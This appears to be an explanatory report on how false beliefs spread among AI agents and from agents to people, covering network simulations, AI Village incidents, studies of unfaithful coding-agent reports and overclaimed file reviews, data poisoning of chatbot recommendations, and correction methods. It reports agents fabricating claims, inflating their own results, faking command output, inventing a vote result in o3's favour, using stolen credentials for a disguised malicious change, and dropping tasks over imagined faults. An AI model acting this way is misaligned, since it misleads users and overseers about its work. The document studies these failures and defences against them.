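More communication may help when agents fail because they don't share what they know, but some models of scientific communities suggest that it can also do harm. Zollman's *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007) used a computer simulation to show that scientists who know less about their colleagues' results can be more reliable as a group, although they take longer to agree.

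Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors who choose between two drugs. Everyone knows that drug A works half the time. Drug B is new and works with a probability of either $0.5+\varepsilon$ or $0.5-\varepsilon$, and in fact it is the better drug. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. The simulation then repeats these steps:

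1. Every doctor who thinks B is more likely to be better gives it to $n$ patients. The others use A.
2. Each doctor sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. Each doctor updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

If B works for $k$ of $n$ patients, the doctor should multiply the odds that B is better by

$$\left(\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}\right)^{2k-n}$$

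The odds that B is better go up if it works for more than half the patients in a batch and down if it works for fewer than half. Zollman set $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, so B works for 501 of every 1,000 patients on average. But in about 46% of batches that size, it works for fewer than 500 by chance. A doctor who is 52% sure that B is better and sees a batch with 485 successes drops to 49% and goes back to A.

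Using A produces no information about B, so once every doctor has gone back to A, nobody will discover the mistake. Similarly, the agents in the ExploitGym case avoided submitting the answers they had, so they could not find out that those answers would pass. They were worse off than the doctors in one respect, because even an agent that submitted its answer could not have told the others the result.

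If all the doctors in a group share their results, one unlucky batch reaches everyone and may put them all off B. If the doctors form a ring and each hears from only two others, the batch affects three people, and someone elsewhere will probably keep using B. Doctors in a ring therefore reach the truth more often, but more slowly.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulation with a much wider range of settings and found that the ring has an advantage only when the two options are almost equally good, the group is small, and each member collects little data per round. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the advantage was below two percentage points when B worked 51% of the time and disappeared at 52.5%. At 52.5%, only about 5% of batches have fewer than 500 successes, so there are few misleading results to spread.

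The ring's delay grows with the size of the group. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the truth in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring reached it every time but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that there are better ways to keep a group from settling too early, such as having some members keep testing the less popular option or requiring more data before anyone decides. They also cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some members only want to promote their own view. In that model, well-connected groups did better, presumably because more honest data reached each member.

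Language-model agents may be especially likely to stop testing too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two peers, one of which was better. In 30 runs per model, agents usually committed to one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it. They often chose the worse one and got no further evidence about the other, although they could have tried it at any time.

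The grid experiment is the closest test of whether sparser communication would help such agents, and its results suggest that it would not. He and colleagues arranged their 16 agents in eight networks. Every agent had three neighbours, but the average number of steps news took to travel from one agent to another ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 across the networks. With random starting points, groups in which news travelled faster earned slightly more, with a gap of about two points between the fastest and slowest networks. People in an earlier experiment had also done better in the faster networks. When all the agents started at the centre, the network made no measurable difference, because they had nothing new to pass on.

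This doesn't refute Zollman, because the grid always gave the exact payoff for a point. The agents could miss a better point, but unlucky results could never make a good point look bad. Zollman's effect appears in conditions closer to those of a few agents comparing two nearly equal methods on small, noisy tests.

Zollman's doctors also share their data, while agents often share only conclusions. In Aydin Mohseni and Cole Williams's model, from *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), members state opinions and feel pressure to agree with their neighbours. These groups always find the truth in the long run, but members of a ring do better in the short run because they are more likely to say what they really think, whereas stated opinions in a star carry little information.

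## How false beliefs pass from agents to people

Everything a person knows about work done by agents may come from those agents, which can leave the person as isolated as the agents in OpenAI's message-board incident. False beliefs reach people through agents' reports on their own work, their analyses of other agents' records, and the public web. People can also give a chatbot a false belief that it then appears to confirm.

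### Reports about work and results

In late 2025, the Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Tekofsky found that most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

The first batch of emails promoted a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied, and it turned the tool down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer's polite refusal showed it had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. The claim became more exaggerated with each round of emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Claude Opus 4.1, which had received one of the refusals, wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally.

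The second batch of emails promoted a puzzle game. No agent had supplied a false claim about it, so Sonnet's misreading can't explain the errors in this batch. Most of the agents began with accurate emails but were inventing things after five to ten messages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from teachers and figures for the number of players. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all accurate.

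The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited email. According to Tekofsky, the organisers had to stop agents in an earlier project from misleading experiment participants about payment and ethics board approval.

These falsehoods led the organisers to look for deliberate deception. They reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. They found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent said it would make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken. This rate doesn't show what share of the falsehoods were lies, because nobody counted all the falsehoods and a summary can leave out an intention that the full text contains.

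Most of the false statements didn't meet this standard. An agent that has lost track of the truth can leave the same record as one that is hiding it. When Sonnet 3.7 invented its player numbers, its reasoning included only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which shows what the numbers were for but not whether Sonnet had any record that they were false. Opus had both the refusal and the "social proof" in its notes and apparently never connected them.

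The Village agents had unusual freedom, but false reports are also common in ordinary programming work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports to developers with the records of what the agents had done. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate collection of 339 such claims, 69% overstated how well the task had gone. One agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. After the user restarted the server and got the same errors, the agent discovered that its code threw away every command because each one began with a comment.

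*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested one kind of easily verified claim by asking agents to review a set of files and report how they did it, then checking which files they had opened. All the files fit within each model's context. The test was lenient, since a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line that appeared in no other file. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs, and 80% of the reports on those runs were misleading. The table shows the results for some of the 12 models.

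| Model | Opened every file (% of runs) | Admitted the gap (%) | Didn't mention the gap (%) | Claimed a full review (%) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
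| All 12 models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

The researchers had planted faults in some of the files to test whether leaving files unopened mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The false claim therefore tended to hide a real gap in the review from the person who had the most reason to know about it.

Dividing the review among subagents got more files opened, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete still came with a misleading report. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

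### Agents that read other agents' records

People who don't have time to check a report can ask another agent to do it. If that agent reads only the report, it may make the same mistake a person would. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI judges treated an agent's confident wording as evidence that it had succeeded. Access to records of the agent's actions helps a great deal. Yang and colleagues' checker, which compares each claim with the agent's earlier actions, scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports.

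The METR and Redwood investigators of the message-board incident had 1.2 million board entries to read, along with the agents' transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed subagents. This work used about $400,000 worth of computing and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR reports that the investigators checked what they could by hand but had to take much of the rest on trust.

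The investigators found that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote up this episode didn't make clear that the change was malicious or that the description was deceptive. The investigators worry that, as a result, their account may be too charitable or may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Their descriptions of what agents were thinking are therefore less reliable than their counts of messages.

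Some errors were simpler. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the analysis agents, since about 5% of the agents in the incident ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model doing the analysis. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught them.

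The investigators changed their prompts, which helped somewhat, and read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves. Their most useful checks compared the agents' work with something they could verify. For example, they picked random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. With the first 285 transcripts, they found the author of only three out of 15 messages about the attack, so most of the relevant transcripts had to be missing. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages, traced only a quarter of them, and then supplied a much larger set of transcripts. In that set, an analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. OpenAI also provided the true times of 20 actions, which showed that the investigators' reconstructed times were accurate to within a few minutes.

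No such answer key exists for motives or deception. An early search for deception missed cases where agents had faked the results of commands in their own transcripts. Follow-up work turned up some examples, and a dedicated search then found at least 96 transcripts with faked results. The investigators think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but nobody could have read that much material in the six days they had.

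### A wristband that did not exist

On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed in its annual consumer rights programme how easily someone can get AI assistants to recommend an invented product. According to Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reporters made up a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, which supposedly had quantum-entanglement sensors, a blood glucose monitor that doesn't pierce the skin, and a very long battery life. They uploaded more than a dozen promotional articles to Liqing GEO, a service for "generative engine optimization", which means publishing material designed to influence what AI models find and recommend. Within hours, two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband when asked about wearable devices.

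China Media Project (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which an industry insider created the product at CCTV's request. The software, sold openly on a Chinese shopping site, produced reviews by made-up customers and experts. Three days later, several platforms were recommending the wristband.

The case was a journalists' test of a product that nobody could buy, although Yu and colleagues describe it as one that harmed users. But providers do charge clients to turn advertisements into what look like an AI's authoritative "standard answers", according to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026). Yicai's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* reports that CCTV found some providers mass-producing false information for this purpose. None of these reports estimates how many people have bought something because of such answers.

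The result is more worrying than the simulated web experiment in one respect. Agents in that experiment searched for the exact wording of the invented claim, so they were almost certain to find the articles that supported it. CCTV's testers asked about wearable devices in general, and the wristband still appeared, even though there are plenty of pages about real products. But the news reports don't give the number of questions the testers asked or how often the wristband failed to appear, so the test doesn't show how reliably the method works.

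ByteDance said such services had not affected its chatbot, Doubao. Alibaba denied only that they had affected the "core reasoning capability" of its Qwen model. That doesn't rule out false answers, because a model can reason correctly from a page that is false.

A person who found a dozen gushing articles about quantum sensors on unfamiliar websites might well become suspicious. An assistant can pass on the recommendation without mentioning these warning signs. Agents also publish their own mistakes, as the Village agents did in their posts about the loan dispute, so the articles don't have to be advertisements.

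### Chatbots and users who confirm each other's beliefs

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the false belief, unlike in the cases above, may start with the person. For example, a user tells a chatbot that they suspect their colleagues are plotting against them. The chatbot tends to agree, partly because its training rewarded answers that people rated highly, and people like agreement. The user takes the fluent, confident reply as outside confirmation and states the suspicion more strongly. This statement becomes part of the chatbot's context and makes its next reply more extreme. Users who come to prefer the chatbot's company may also see fewer people who would disagree.

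The user is double counting evidence, the same mistake that makes copies persuasive. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the suspicion was true, even many replies from it are no evidence that the suspicion is true.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop in 300 simulated ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both the user and the chatbot. The researchers varied how paranoid the user was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that encouraged paranoia to one that asked questions. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. The result shows that the model adapts to a paranoid partner, but the researchers acknowledge that the simulation can't show how a real person would react. They had also instructed the model to play these parts, and newer models may behave differently.

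The evidence from real people is mostly individual cases. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British clinics. In the United States, a former technology executive killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed his delusion that she was poisoning him. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that many of the people in the reported cases already had mental health conditions.

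As with the older reports of folie à deux, nobody knows whether the people in these cases would have become delusional anyway. Because ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when Dohnány and colleagues wrote, many users would have developed psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. People who are becoming ill may also talk to chatbots more because they are lonely or can't sleep.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that the field has no systematic research, only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries. They also argue that the popular term "AI psychosis" lumps together different conditions. A delusion about a chatbot doesn't reveal its cause, just as a person's belief that the neighbours are spying on them could come from schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, each of which may need different treatment.

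They regard the comparison with folie à deux as more figurative than accurate. The classic description supports them, because a chatbot that agrees with whatever it hears is more like the passive companion than the dominant inducer. Dohnány and colleagues themselves do not strongly claim that a chatbot has beliefs. The comparison still fits cases where a companion's agreement strengthened the first person's delusion, as the daughter's visits did for her mother in Geneva.

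Nielsen and Osler are more concerned about a change they call existential drift, which need not involve any false belief. Someone who constantly talks to an agreeable chatbot may feel in touch with a shared world while living in an increasingly private one. This would be harder to detect than a delusion, because the person might answer every factual question correctly.

### How often people check

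False reports would do less damage if people routinely checked them, but the research on agents' reports gives only indirect evidence of how often they do. Tang and colleagues identified 1,221 cases of inaccurate reporting from developers' corrections and objections, and Yang and colleagues began with those cases. Smyth and colleagues report that Tang's study covered 20,574 sessions. If those cases come from all of these sessions, developers visibly objected to a false report in at most 6% of sessions. Yet 37% of the reports that Yang and colleagues sampled, one per session, contained an unfaithful claim.

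This comparison suggests that most false claims go unchallenged, but it is rough. The samples differ, and a developer may fix a problem without mentioning it or ignore a false claim that doesn't matter.

When developers objected and the agent admitted the error, resolving it took another 4.3 messages from the user on average and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking between messages. About 40% of the users' messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions. Because Yang and colleagues included only cases where the agent backed down, their figures don't measure how often people overrule an agent that insists it is right, or how often they overrule an agent that is right.

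In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of users' complaints about agent failures involved an agent that misstated what it had done. One user discovered only later that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it said it had updated. These complaints cover only the misstatements that users eventually noticed.

How easily someone can check a claim depends on where the evidence is. When Village viewers asked for the result of a vote on whether o3 should stay in charge, o3 made up a result in its own favour. Sonnet 3.7 looked at the votes and found that nine of the 13 were against o3. To check whether an agent has read every file, a user needs a record of everything the agent opened, and the final report doesn't contain one.

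## Why false beliefs outlast their source, and what corrects them

An operator needs only seconds to shut down an agent that is spreading a false claim, but experiments with agents suggest that this achieves little unless someone also deals with the false claims it left behind. In people, separating someone who has adopted another person's delusion from that person sometimes ends the shared delusion.

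### What remains when the source agent stops

Yu and colleagues let the source agent send messages and publish articles through round 4 of their simulation, then made it inactive. Its articles stayed online, and the other five agents kept their notes and went on searching, talking and publishing until round 10. The researchers ran this test with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in groups where every agent could message all the others.

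Acceptance hardly changed between round 5 and round 10. With Qwen3-8B, it was 95.5% in both rounds for the most plausible claims and fell from 71.4% to 71.1% for the "impossible" ones. The largest change for either model at any level of plausibility was 0.8 percentage points. Keeping the source agent active to the end would have raised acceptance by at most 2.6 points.

This is less surprising because the evidence for the claim got no weaker when the source agent left. The source agent had already published five articles, more than enough to fill a page of search results, and agents that still accepted the claim could keep publishing. If four of the five agents did so in every round from 5 to 10, they would add 24 articles.

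The articles were probably the main reason the claims persisted, since Qwen3-8B accepted about as many claims with web search alone as with every channel on. But the researchers never deleted the articles while leaving the notes, or the reverse, so they can't say how long notes alone would sustain a belief. The Village's contact list suggests that notes can sustain one for days, with some help from chat and an empty file.

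*When Truth Is Distributed* measured how much damage a false statement does after the agent that made it has left. As before, five agents pooled their testimony about a story to work out where an object had ended up, but this time a key witness left once all five had testified. The other four, who together had enough information to find the answer, discussed the question for three rounds and voted. The researchers ran 120 stories with GPT-5.5 and varied only what the witness said before leaving.

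At least three of the four agents voted for the right location in 93 stories when the witness had said nothing relevant, but in only 37 when it had lied. The results were similar when the liar stayed and kept arguing, so most of the harm came from the original statement. In the last round, the remaining agents still cited the false testimony 273 times and agreed with it 197 of those times, although more than 90% of their messages cited the true testimony.

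These figures make the agents look somewhat worse than they were. The researchers designed the stories so that, with the lie included, the public evidence fitted two endings, depending on which of two witnesses was unreliable. A vote of "unknown" was therefore defensible, and only votes for the false location were clear mistakes.

For the same reason, a second opinion helped only in part. The researchers had three extra agents with no first-hand knowledge read finished discussions, this time from runs where the liar was present throughout. A majority of these observers chose the true location in 32 runs and the false one in 18, compared with 31 and 51 for the participants. When observers joined the discussion instead, false majorities fell by 90%, but correct ones also became rarer. Observers can stop a group from settling on an error, but they have no evidence of their own to add.

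### Why retractions often fail in people

People also keep using information after someone has retracted it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a report that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire. The report later retracts this, and the researchers ask questions such as what could have caused the explosions. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, people usually cite the liquids less after the correction, but often still more than people who never read about them. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* finds the effect even in people who remember the correction and in people warned in advance that misinformation tends to persist. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes the usual benefit of a retraction as slight.

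The two main explanations may both be right. One is that people store the claim and the retraction side by side, and the claim comes to mind more easily. The other is that people build up an account of what happened and don't fully revise it. If the liquids didn't cause the fire, the account is missing a cause, and people may prefer a false cause to none. A retraction works better when it fills that gap, for example with evidence of arson, but some of the effect often remains.

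Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the second explanation on 435 people in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. Participants read that a waterworks had shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, then that there was no evidence against the company. Each statement came from either a journalist or a blogger. When participants knew the source before reading the statement, a journalist's retraction reduced the influence of the accusation more than a blogger's did. When they learned the source only afterwards, the source made no difference. People apparently weigh a statement as they read it and don't reassess it when they later learn who made it.

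An agent may have even less chance to reassess a claim, because its notes often no longer name the source. If it later learns that o3 is unreliable, it can't tell which claims in its notes came from o3.

A correction may also leave agents with a gap in their explanation of what happened. When people told the Village agents that the contact list had never existed, the agents still had an empty file with the list's name. Telling them that o3 made up the list and Sonnet created the file by mistake would have explained both the list and the file. Nobody has tested whether such a correction would have ended the search sooner.

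*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found that a retraction worked better on people when it came with an explicit reminder of the original claim. This contradicts the worry of some writers that quoting a false claim to correct it will strengthen it, because repeated statements tend to seem truer.

### How models respond to retractions and to each other

Language models can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a conclusion that is still correct after one reason for it is withdrawn. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told models to choose the candidate with priority or, if there was none, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had priority, so the models picked B. The researchers then withdrew B's priority. When B also had the highest score, B was still the right choice, but ten open models stuck with B only 46.7%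 of the time. When the withdrawal should have changed the answer, they got it right 93.1% of the time.

Letting the models write a short explanation first raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to check the remaining evidence helped much less, adding an average of 3.2 points across four kinds of problem in the five models tested. All of these models were fairly small (32 billion parameters or fewer), so the best current ones may do better. Still, an agent that changes its answer after a correction may only be reacting to the fact that someone objected.

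Other agents also do not reliably correct false beliefs. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small models answer a question, read the answers of six simulated agents and then answer again. When all six were wrong, the models gave up 62.9% of their correct answers, compared with 15.6% when the six disagreed. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% when the six disagreed.

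The gap between the two increases (47.3 and 18.8 points) exaggerates the difference. The comparison condition already favoured the truth, because three of the six simulated agents gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. This left more room for wrong answers to do harm than for right answers to help. The questions the models first got wrong were probably harder too. Finally, the simulated agents gave no reasons for their answers, and an answer alone does little to help a model that misunderstood the question.

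Real discussion doesn't guarantee correction either. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, agents that had read a misleading passage and started out wrong ended up right in 10 to 36% of cases. Adding more uninformed peers clearly helped only one of the three models, Llama-3.3, whose correction rate rose from 15% with two such peers to 36% with four.

### An article to find or a notice to read

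Using Qwen3-8B, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of correcting a group after the source agent had left. In one, they added a single refuting article for each claim to the simulated web after round 5, where agents could find it by searching. In the other, they sent every agent a message headed "Platform Fact-Check Notice" that quoted the claim, called it false and told the agents not to treat or share it as fact.

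| Correction after round 5 | Acceptance in round 10 (%) | Claims all five accept (%) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 84.4 | 81.5 |
| Refuting article on the web | 57.1 | 53.0 |
| Notice to every agent | 27.8 | 10.9 |

Both did more than general precautions taken from the start, and neither eliminated the false beliefs.

The notice may have worked better simply because every agent was certain to receive it. The refuting article had to compete for three places in the search results with the source agent's five articles and whatever the others had written. All the agents also searched for the same sentence, so in any round the article reached either the whole group or nobody. In the table, groups that got the article still nearly always agreed. Claims that all five agents accepted account for 53.0 of the 57.1 points, and divided groups account for only 4.1. With the notice, divided groups account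 for 16.9 of the 27.8 points, so agents that had all received the same message reacted to it differently.

The two corrections also differed in content. The notice said the claim was false, but the refuting articles argued only that a supporting post didn't prove it, as the researchers had told the model writing them to do. An agent could agree with such an article and still think the claim was probably true.

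The notice also had the platform's authority and contained a command. If those persuaded the agents, anyone able to imitate the notice could also talk agents out of a true belief. Xie and colleagues found that phrases such as "verified by admin" got false claims into most groups' finished work. Yu and colleagues used no true claims, so they couldn't check whether the notice made agents better informed or just more obedient. A fair comparison would send the full refuting article to every agent and put the notice's text on the web.

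Neither correction removed the false articles. Agents also published only when they accepted a claim, so those that changed their minds stopped publishing about it, while the rest could keep adding articles supporting it. Letting corrected agents publish retractions, or taking the false articles down, might lower acceptance further, but the study didn't test either after a correction.

### The agent that believed in an adversary

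In June 2026, the Village's operators asked its other agents to correct Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that had been running there for over 1,400 hours. Gemini had come to believe that a "hostile, intelligent adversary" was sabotaging its computer. It had written a manifesto about this and was trying to publish it by installing Hyphanet, a network designed to resist censorship.

Gemini could fit almost any result to its belief in an adversary's blockade. When it searched for a tool to take down its firewall and got an ordinary page of results, it concluded that its precise wording had slipped past the adversary's filter. If the search had failed, it would have taken that as proof of the blockade.

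On 22 June, the operators told the other agents to help Gemini while staying "true to what you think is logical and real". AI Village's *Saving Gemini* and AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describe what followed, though part of the second account is a model-written summary that carries a warning about inaccuracies. Several agents told Gemini that there was no adversary, and others urged it not to touch the firewall. Claude Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections Gemini had noticed were normal firewall behaviour. GPT-5.4 checked Hyphanet's download page and found it loaded.

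Most importantly, they got Gemini to test the network itself by fetching a web page with a simple command and doing a dry run of a software installation. Both tests would have failed if something were blocking the network, but both worked. Gemini announced that this "conclusively disproves my network blockade hypothesis" and retracted its claims about an adversary.

AI Village says the turnaround took nine minutes. The time stamps in the model-written summary suggest it took longer, because the operators' message is from 16:00 and the agents were still arguing with Gemini at 17:04. Either way, it was quick for a belief that had lasted weeks. The full correction was in Gemini's memory at the end of the day and was still there a week later.

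The tests plausibly explain why Gemini retracted its theory. The agents looking for o3's contact list had only been told that it didn't exist, whereas Gemini saw results that its theory had ruled out. But about fifteen agents were also pressing Gemini to change its mind, so hard that Claude Opus 4.8 suggested they back off and wait. Models often give in to unanimous peers even when those peers are wrong, so Gemini might have retracted without the tests.

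Gemini then began to blame bugs for its failed actions, when it had mostly clicked in the wrong place. AI Village writes, "Instead of everything being a delusion, everything is now a bug." The tests had shown that the network worked, but they hadn't explained why so many of Gemini's actions failed, and Gemini settled on another false explanation. The correction still helped somewhat, because Gemini went back to working on the Village's goals, though no more successfully than before.

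An earlier correction gave the right explanation but didn't last. Kozobarich and Horwitz report in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that the Village's director told the agents their supposed bugs were mainly user error. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this and wrote in its memory that every named failure in its catalogue came from its own mistakes. It called the episode "The Great Misinterpretation" and dated it to day 252 of the project, but by day 447 it was fighting the adversary. A week is therefore too short to tell whether the June correction will last.

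Gemini 3 Pro received the same kind of correction but remembered it differently. It asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer couldn't. Gemini then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself through careful testing, and didn't mention the director. The conclusion was correct, but the entry left out that the director had been right when Gemini doubted him, which would have been useful the next time he corrected it.

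By then the belief in bugs had also spread. Kozobarich and Horwitz, outside observers of the Village, describe Claude agents that stopped attempting tasks because the Geminis had convinced them that the environment was broken. Correcting the two Geminis would not have changed what those agents had written in their own notes.

### What a correction has to reach

Suppose someone finds out that the hall in the earlier example seats 140 people, not 400. A message to the team corrects every agent that reads it, but only until the program next clears their contexts. To last longer, the correction has to be in their notes. It also has to be in the shared plan and on the event page, or the next agent to search will find 400 again.

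The wording of a correction also matters. A page that reads "some sources give the capacity as 400" still spreads the error, as the softened articles did in Liu's experiment. Writing "The hall seats 140; an earlier version of this page wrongly gave 400" corrects the figure and alerts readers who saw the old one.

Conclusions that no longer mention the mistake are the hardest to correct. Agent B's plan to sell 300 tickets depends on the wrong capacity of 400 but doesn't include that number, so a search for 400 won't find the plan.

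Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this problem in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), using agents that publish software. In one of their simulated histories, an agent checks a library and records that it passed. The library relies on an AI model that relies on a signing key. Twenty-two conversations later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid. Six conversations after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent finds its note that the library passed and publishes the library. The note was true when the agent wrote it, but it doesn't mention the key.

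Agents with an ordinary memory published 62% of the items that had become invalid in this way. Agents that could see the whole memory at once still published 25%. The researchers then had the agent record what each result depended on. A program used these records to withdraw any result whose support had failed, and the figure dropped to 0.3%. This also took 37% fewer checks than rechecking everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was just as safe, but took 32% more checks than following the recorded links.

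This works only if the records are complete. When the user mentioned an item's dependencies in one conversation and the agent checked the item in another, the agents missed more of the links and published 9.4 to 22.1% of the invalid items.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that agents answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly when a correction fixed a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, compared with 99.6% when it also removed the conclusion. The later the correction came, the more conclusions had built up on the error and the wider this gap became.

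Only about a quarter of the conclusions connected to a corrected fact needed changing, however. For example, if a team needs a hall with either parking or a station nearby, and its notes say a hall has both, that hall still qualifies because of the station even if someone discovers that there is no parking. Reworking each affected conclusion is therefore better than deleting it, especially since the models that Park and colleagues tested tended to throw out conclusions that were still justified.

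A model can help find the conclusions that need correcting. Chae and colleagues asked a model to record which facts supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these links from a corrected fact reached only about half of the conclusions connected to it, but 95 to 100% of those that had become wrong. Following the same number of randomly chosen links reached about two-thirds of the wrong conclusions.

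Old records can still be useful after a correction. *PACMI* (2026) applies an idea from 1970s AI research, in which a program tracks the reasons for each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion when those reasons no longer hold. The paper's method marks a record as no longer valid without deleting it, because the record is still the right answer to a question about the past. If someone asks why the team sold 300 tickets, the answer is that the team believed the hall seated 400.

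In their experiments, Wang, Chae and their colleagues tracked dependencies within a single agent's memory. In a group, the error about the hall passes from A's plan to B's event page and then to C's notes, and no single memory system covers all three. If a listings site has copied B's page, a full correction also requires a person or agent to find the copy and ask the site to change it.

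## Measures that keep a false belief from spreading

Stopping a false claim early is usually easier than correcting it later, when the correction may have to reach every note, page and plan that the claim has influenced. A group can try to stop the claim when an agent writes it down, when another agent reads it, when that agent decides whether to accept it, or when it spreads to the rest of the group.

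### Recording a claim with its evidence

Most shared notes contain only statements. A log with provenance fields also records where each statement came from, what evidence supports it and who has checked it.

In an invented example, four agents are writing a report on a town's bus service. Agent A's notes mention a passenger survey that never took place, and A writes in the shared log that 212 passengers answered it. With an ordinary log, agent B would start drafting a chapter on the results. In the log used here, A must name its evidence. Agents may not build on an entry marked "unverified", and only an agent other than the author may change that mark, after opening the evidence.

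| Field | When A writes the entry | After B checks it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claim | 212 passengers answered the survey | 212 passengers answered the survey |
| Source | Agent A's notes | Agent A's notes |
| Evidence | survey_final.csv in the shared folder | No such file; no invitations in the outbox |
| Checked by | Nobody | Agent B, 14:20 |
| Status | Unverified | Not found, do not use |

B looks for the file and doesn't find it. It then looks for other traces a real survey would have left, such as invitations in the team's outbox, and finds none. When B asks A about the survey, A can only point to its own notes.

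A careless check could still let the claim through. In the Village, Sonnet created an empty file with the contact list's name, and a checker that looked only for the name would have approved it. B should therefore record something from inside the file, such as the number of rows. B might also report a check it never made, as agents did when they falsely claimed to have reviewed every file. The program that runs the agents can prevent this by filling in the "checked by" field from its own record of which files each agent opened.

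The log would not catch an error in a genuine source. If a website gives the wrong capacity for a hall, B will open the page, find the number and mark the entry as verified.

The fields also don't help if readers ignore them. In Kwon's tests, naming a source barely changed what agents did with a claim, while adding the word "probably" at least halved the number of times they wrongly granted access. It may therefore be safer for software to enforce the status, for example by hiding unverified entries from an agent that is making plans.

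The main drawback of having a second agent check entries is the time it takes. In Liu's games with hidden rules, about one in 20 facts in the later notes was wrong. At that rate, a group that checks everything makes about 20 checks for each error it finds, so it makes sense to start with the entries that other work depends on.

A group can also limit who may write to its shared memory. Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that this works only if the limit covers the agent that is wrong. Stopping the five uninstructed agents from publishing barely lowered acceptance of the false belief, because the source agent kept writing. An operator rarely knows in advance which agent will be wrong. A strict limit can also keep agents that disagree from publishing their objections. When Yu and colleagues let agents publish their doubts as well as their agreement, acceptance fell slightly.

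### Warnings and labels for the reader

The easiest measure is to add a sentence to an agent's instructions. Yu and colleagues told the uninstructed agents to form their own judgment and to assess information from others before relying on it. Acceptance after ten rounds fell from 84.4% to 79.7%, so the reminder prevented about one acceptance in 18.

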